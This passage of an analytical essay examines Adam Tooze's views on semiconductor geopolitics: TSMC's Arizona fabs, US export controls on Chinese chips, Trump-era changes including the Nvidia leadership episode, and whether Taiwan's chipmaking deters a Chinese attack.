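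Tariffs and trade policy are a more plausible influence on the later pledges, which came without any announced increase in TSMC's grant. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade and investment deal. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says the deal calls for Taiwanese companies to invest $250 billion directly, plus another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to the United States. The department attributes TSMC's July pledge to the deal. Fortune (2026) reported that Wei told investors that month the money was to meet "strong multiyear demand" from American customers.

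Demand affected the schedule. TSMC originally planned to open its second fab in 2026, then delayed it, partly because it was unsure about its CHIPS Act funding. By December 2025 it was reportedly bringing production forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive attributed the change to AI orders. Tooze argued in 2024 that governments move too slowly for the chip market. The Department of Commerce didn't announce its first final CHIPS Act award until September 2024, long after the shortage that had prompted the law. But by then the AI boom was creating a new need for the same fabs, which complicates his argument.

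### How much would stay in Taiwan?

Supply security is the best argument for the Arizona fabs, and the one Tooze addresses least in his 2024 column. He dismissed much of the American alarm about China, calling the country a "full spectrum scapegoat", but he didn't discuss what American companies would do if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan's chips.

For now, Arizona would be a limited backup. Its one working fab can't make TSMC's newest chips, and the chips it does make still need packaging, the step that connects the bare silicon to other parts and encloses it. Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* reports that more than 95 per cent of packaging and assembly facilities are in Taiwan, China and Southeast Asia, so a chip made in Phoenix may still have to cross the Pacific before anyone can use it. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026.

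The completed site would be a much better backup. In April 2025, when the planned investment was $165 billion, Wei said Arizona would eventually have about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at two nanometres and below. Nearly all of the other 70 per cent would be in Taiwan.

The fabs announced in July 2026 should raise Arizona's share of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Four of the six fabs in the earlier plan were for two nanometres or below, and the new pledge adds at least four more. If the new ones are the same size and TSMC builds nothing in Taiwan beyond its earlier plans, Arizona's share would rise to about 46 per cent. TSMC is likely to keep expanding in Taiwan, so the real share will probably be lower. Even if TSMC completes everything it has promised, more than half of this capacity would probably still be in Taiwan.

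## Where do chips fit in Tooze's account of the rivalry between the United States and China?

The United States pays companies to build fabs at home and restricts sales to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. Tooze sees both policies as part of one effort to keep America ahead. He thinks this effort makes conflict more likely, and since 2020 he has argued that Washington should seek a settlement with Beijing instead.

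### From trade to technology

In "Whose Century?", a July 2020 essay for the London Review of Books, Tooze wrote that the Trump administration was waging an "all-out campaign" against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. The administration had told allies that it would share less intelligence with countries that let Huawei into their 5G networks.

Much of the essay is about whose interests American trade policy served. Tooze agrees with the journalists Bob Davis and Lingling Wei, whose book he was reviewing, that from 1994 it served American business, more or less as business defined its interests. Companies wanted Chinese customers and cheap Chinese labour, and they got both over the objections of American trade unions. They treated each investment as a private decision, although together these decisions were changing the balance of power between states.

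By 2020 companies had much less control over the policy. That January, China promised Trump it would buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Tooze noted that chipmakers wanted to stay out of the deal so they would not have to rearrange their supply chains to help Chinese officials meet a target.

Tooze wrote that the real stakes in the quarrel between the United States and China were "technological leadership and national security". Matthew Klein and Michael Pettis, whose book he called brilliant, trace the trade conflict to inequality. They argue that Chinese households earn too little to buy what the country makes, so the surplus goes abroad and American factory workers lose their jobs. Higher Chinese incomes would shrink the imbalance, but Tooze doubted that this would end the quarrel, because Washington was by then arguing less about soybeans and factory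 jobs than about microchips, cloud computing and 5G.

Tooze explained that after the Cold War, the United States was so far ahead that it could treat China's growth as harmless. By 2020, American hawks believed that every technology China acquired shifted the balance of power against the United States. Tooze agreed that growth brings power, but he called for détente, a long-term coexistence with a Chinese government that would not become liberal, in which the United States might end up as the junior partner.

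### What the export controls restrict, and why TSMC obeys them

The campaign against Huawei had already reached Taiwan. In May 2020 the US Department of Commerce extended its rules to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went much further. *A Seismic Shift*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the new rules the most expansive export control action in decades. They stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. They also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and for fabs making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, with separate limits for memory. Sellers could apply for a licence, but *Biden's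 Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022) describes licences as hard to get. It says the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" China's chipmaking.

The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that it now needed as large a lead as possible.

TSMC is a Taiwanese company, but Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. A Chinese company might design a powerful AI processor and order it from TSMC. Because TSMC's fab contains American machines, TSMC would need an American licence to make the processor if it exceeded the limits. A foundry that ignored the rule could lose its American customers and its supply of machines and spare parts.

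The first version of the rules restricted an AI chip only if it exceeded limits on both how fast it computed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 for China. It computed as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, so it was not restricted. The American government closed this gap in October 2023 by changing the test. The Bloomberg report that Tooze reprinted that month also described new checks on shipments through third countries, and a list of Chinese chip designers whose orders foreign manufacturers could fill only with an American licence.

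Tooze's phrase "playing aggressive defense" fits the controls, because Washington says it is protecting a lead but does so by damaging China's industry.

### "Asking for a fight"

Tooze makes his fullest argument against the controls in *America Has Dictated Its Economic Peace Terms to China*, a *Foreign Policy* column from April 2023. Janet Yellen, Biden's treasury secretary, had just given a speech meant to reassure Beijing. She said America had no reason to stifle China's modernisation and would restrict trade only where national security required it.

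Tooze replied that her promise makes sense only if the technologies that matter for security are incidental to economic growth, and he didn't think they were. By his account, the United States had already tried to hobble Huawei, sanctioned the entire chip supply chain and restricted trade with most of China's major research universities. So in practice, Washington was deciding which kinds of growth China could have. Japan and Germany had accepted American leadership after their defeat in 1945, but Tooze thought China would accept nothing less than parity. He concluded that the United States was "simply asking for a fight" if it would not negotiate.

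Yellen visited Beijing that July, just after China had announced restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Tooze (2023), in *Chartbook 225 Not de-escalation, or economic peace, but managed tension*, wrote that the main issue between the two countries was "the risk of war". Sullivan had promised "a small yard with a high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Tooze saw this as an attempt to manage the tension, which might still escalate. He compared the two governments to boxers in an "open-ended sparring match", neither of them looking for a knockout. That is hard to reconcile with Sheehan's reading of the 2022 rules, which seem to have been meant to put China's most advanced fabs out of action.

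Defenders of the controls see them as a response to a real military threat. In *Biden declares economic war on the Chinese semiconductor industry* (2022), the economics blogger Noah Smith (Noahpinion) pointed out that chips are essential to everything military and that China still imports many of them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from the West's Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, reports that the controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and limited their yields of usable chips.

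Tooze does not dispute the military value of chips, and he agrees with defenders of broad controls that civilian and military technology are hard to separate. The defenders conclude that only broad controls can work, because an AI chip sold to a shopping company can end up in a weapons laboratory. Tooze argues that broad controls in effect limit China's development, and that Beijing is bound to resist them.

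The shortages show that the controls slowed China down, but not that the delay was worth the hostility it caused. Tooze calls for negotiation in his column, but he doesn't say which chips America should sell or what China should offer in return. Without those details, a government worried about Chinese missiles has little reason to give up a policy that is at least partly working.

### Why Tooze does not expect China to replace America

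Some writers on the left describe the conflict in harsher terms. New Left Review's *Circuits of War* calls the October 2022 controls a declaration of world war that no news station reported. New Left Review's *Strategies of Denial* traces Biden's industrial policy to the rivalry with China. Tooze largely agrees on this point. In words quoted by Baird, he accused both Biden and Trump of wanting to hold China back "by any means necessary". Spectre's *"Bidenomics" in the International Context* (2024) borrows his boxing comparison to describe the rivalry.

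The deeper disagreement is about causes. In 2019 the Marxist historian Perry Anderson complained that Tooze's books plunge the reader into events without explaining the structures beneath them, and linked this to Tooze's liberal politics. Anderson was writing about earlier books, but his complaint also applies to the boxing comparison, which describes how the two governments behave but explains little about why they are fighting.

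Tooze responded in a 2024 interview with the *Shanghai Review of Books*, which he republished as *Chartbook 341 On thinking in medias res*. He admitted to having "an intellectual problem with structure" but denied that it was a weakness. He said that everyone, including Marxists, has to interpret history from inside it, and that nobody can assume the relevant structures are already known.

Tooze rejects hegemonic succession, the theory that the world has one leading power at a time and that a new one takes over when the old one declines. The sociologist Giovanni Arrighi traced such a sequence from Genoa to the Dutch Republic, then Britain and the United States. China would be the obvious next power in the sequence. Tooze objects that the theory is falsely reassuring because it makes today's disorder look temporary and familiar. It also assumes that the same mechanism works in every century,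 which he doesn't believe.

Tooze still expects American dominance to end. In 2020, in ChinaTalk's *Adam Tooze on World Order, Then and Now*, he predicted "some sort of multi-polar order". In a Berlin speech of June 2025, published as *Towards the Next World Order*, he said there was little evidence that China wanted to build an American-style system. He thought it was instead reshaping the world piece by piece, through investment, technological links and a growing military presence. He again called the present turning point unprecedented when he spoke in Beijing in March 2026, according to Columbia Global Centers' *Adam Tooze and Wang Hui Rethink Global History in Beijing* (2026).

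Tooze does not apply this argument to chips in the interview, but it has consequences for them. If one country must inherit America's position, advanced chips seem to be part of that position, and keeping them from China might stop it from taking America's place. If there is nothing to inherit, the United States could hold its lead in chips and still lose its dominance. Tooze's *2024 State of Asia Address*, given in Zurich the day after Trump's re-election, supports this second view. He said that China already "entirely dominates" world manufacturing as a whole, and that Western carmakers were starting to ask for a place in Chinese supply chains.

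He also questioned how much of the lead in chips is America's own. When Washington wanted to replace Huawei's 5G equipment, it had to rely on Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. It relies on Taiwanese and South Korean companies to make chips in the United States. He argued that the United States had become more dependent on the rest of Asia by trying to do without China.

But chips may be unlike other industries. If AI speeds up research in every field, a lead in chips could become a lead in weapons, medicine and manufacturing, and the hawks would be right to treat it as decisive. In 2024, Tooze told his Shanghai interviewer that he wasn't sure whether people were overhyping AI, and that it had not yet changed much. AI systems have improved greatly since then, which makes the objection stronger.

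### Trump, Nvidia and the rules since 2025

American policy has become less consistent under Trump. In the summer of 2025 his administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a processor designed to comply with the controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the decision angered Washington's national security experts. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.

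The next major change tightened the controls. Chinese companies could avoid them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that since 19 November companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese customers. Whether a data centre can legally use a processor that TSMC makes for Nvidia may now depend on who rents it.

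The gap seems to have mattered. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

Three days after the rule took effect, Trump intervened at Nvidia. CBS News' *Nvidia's board preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang, sources say* (2026) had reported on 11 November that the directors were about to remove Huang, the company's co-founder. He was alleged to have had an affair with a woman whom American intelligence agencies believed to be a Chinese asset. The board removed him, and on 17 November its chairman told investors that Nvidia did not intend to bring him back.

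On 22 November Trump telephoned a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, and the next day Nvidia announced that the directors had agreed unanimously. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance had also pressed them. Nvidia said in a statement that "input from senior levels" of the government had convinced the board that Huang posed no security risk (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). The company had not finished its own investigation, according to *Nvidia's one-man board* (Basu, 2026). Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 31 per cent.

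In a brief comment on 26 November in *Top Links 1297 Nvidia shambles*, Tooze wrote that Trump and Vance had persuaded the board that Huang was not a security risk, and added, "It was that way around!" His surprise is understandable, since governments usually warn companies about spies.

Tooze wrote in "Whose Century?" that Trump's obsession with the stock market kept getting in the way of his economic nationalism, and the episode fits that description. Basu likewise reports that Trump thought Huang's return essential to confidence in the AI industry. The episode fits less well with the claim that Trump wants to hold China back by any means necessary, since he approved the H200 sales and dismissed his own intelligence agencies' warnings.

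### Would chips protect Taiwan?

In the 2020 ChinaTalk interview, the host asked Tooze whether Hitler's decision to go to war held any lessons about Xi Jinping and Taiwan. Tooze thought Stalin was a closer comparison. Hitler believed time was against him and gambled, while Stalin believed it was on his side and could wait. China has an ageing population and a growing rival in India, but Tooze pointed out that these pressures work over decades. He took Beijing's determination to find "a new solution for Taiwan" seriously, but he saw no "ticking clock" behind it. He worried more about the American side, where some of Trump's officials seemed to regard relative decline as the end of the world.

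He gave that answer two years before the October 2022 controls, which may have changed Beijing's calculations. Waiting still makes sense for China if Chinese fabs are catching up despite the controls, but it makes less sense if they are falling further behind each year.

Tooze does not say in these essays and interviews whether Taiwan's chips deter an attack or invite one. The best-known argument that they deter one is the "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book. According to this argument, China would hurt itself by attacking, because its factories put Taiwanese chips into the phones and computers they export. The United States would also have a strong reason to defend the island, because its own companies can't do without TSMC.

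The first part has become weaker. China can no longer freely buy TSMC's most advanced chips, so it would lose fewer of them in a war. In August 2022, Smith predicted that Washington would use export controls as its main economic weapon if China attacked Taiwan. Washington imposed controls two months later, in peacetime, and controls already in place can't deter China much. China would still lose Taiwan's older chips, and America could still threaten wider controls.

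Losing access to chips is also only one of the harms Beijing would weigh. Suppose it put the total harm of a war at 100, counting deaths, sanctions and the risk of defeat, and lost chips made up 10 of that. Without the chips, the total would be 90, so the shield would change the decision only if Beijing valued control of Taiwan at between 90 and 100. China claimed the island for decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders may well value it at far more than 100.

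China would gain little by capturing Taiwan's fabs, though some people fear that they make the island a target. The fabs would soon stop working without foreign machines, parts and software. More worryingly, China might accept their destruction. If American AI companies depend on TSMC and Chinese ones have had to learn to manage without it, the loss would hurt America more.

Tooze's view of the war in Ukraine suggests some caution about all of these arguments. In the Shanghai interview he agreed with the political scientist John Mearsheimer that the tension between Russia and the West had deep causes, but he denied that those causes explained Putin's decision to invade. By the same reasoning, the location of the world's fabs can affect how damaging a war over Taiwan would be, but nobody can predict from it whether Xi will start one.

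The American effort to bring chipmaking home affects the second part of the shield. If Apple and Nvidia could get everything they needed from Arizona, an American president would have less economic reason to fight for Taiwan. But Arizona is unlikely to supply that much even if TSMC builds everything it has promised there. The United States had other reasons to support Taiwan long before it needed the chips. In 1979, eight years before TSMC opened, Congress passed the law that commits America to supplying the island with defensive weapons.

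Reshoring could even make America readier to defend Taiwan. A president who depends completely on TSMC's fabs in Taiwan might give in to a Chinese blockade to keep the chips coming, because fighting could destroy the fabs. With a working supply in Arizona, losing those fabs would do the United States less harm, though protecting them would also be a weaker reason to fight.
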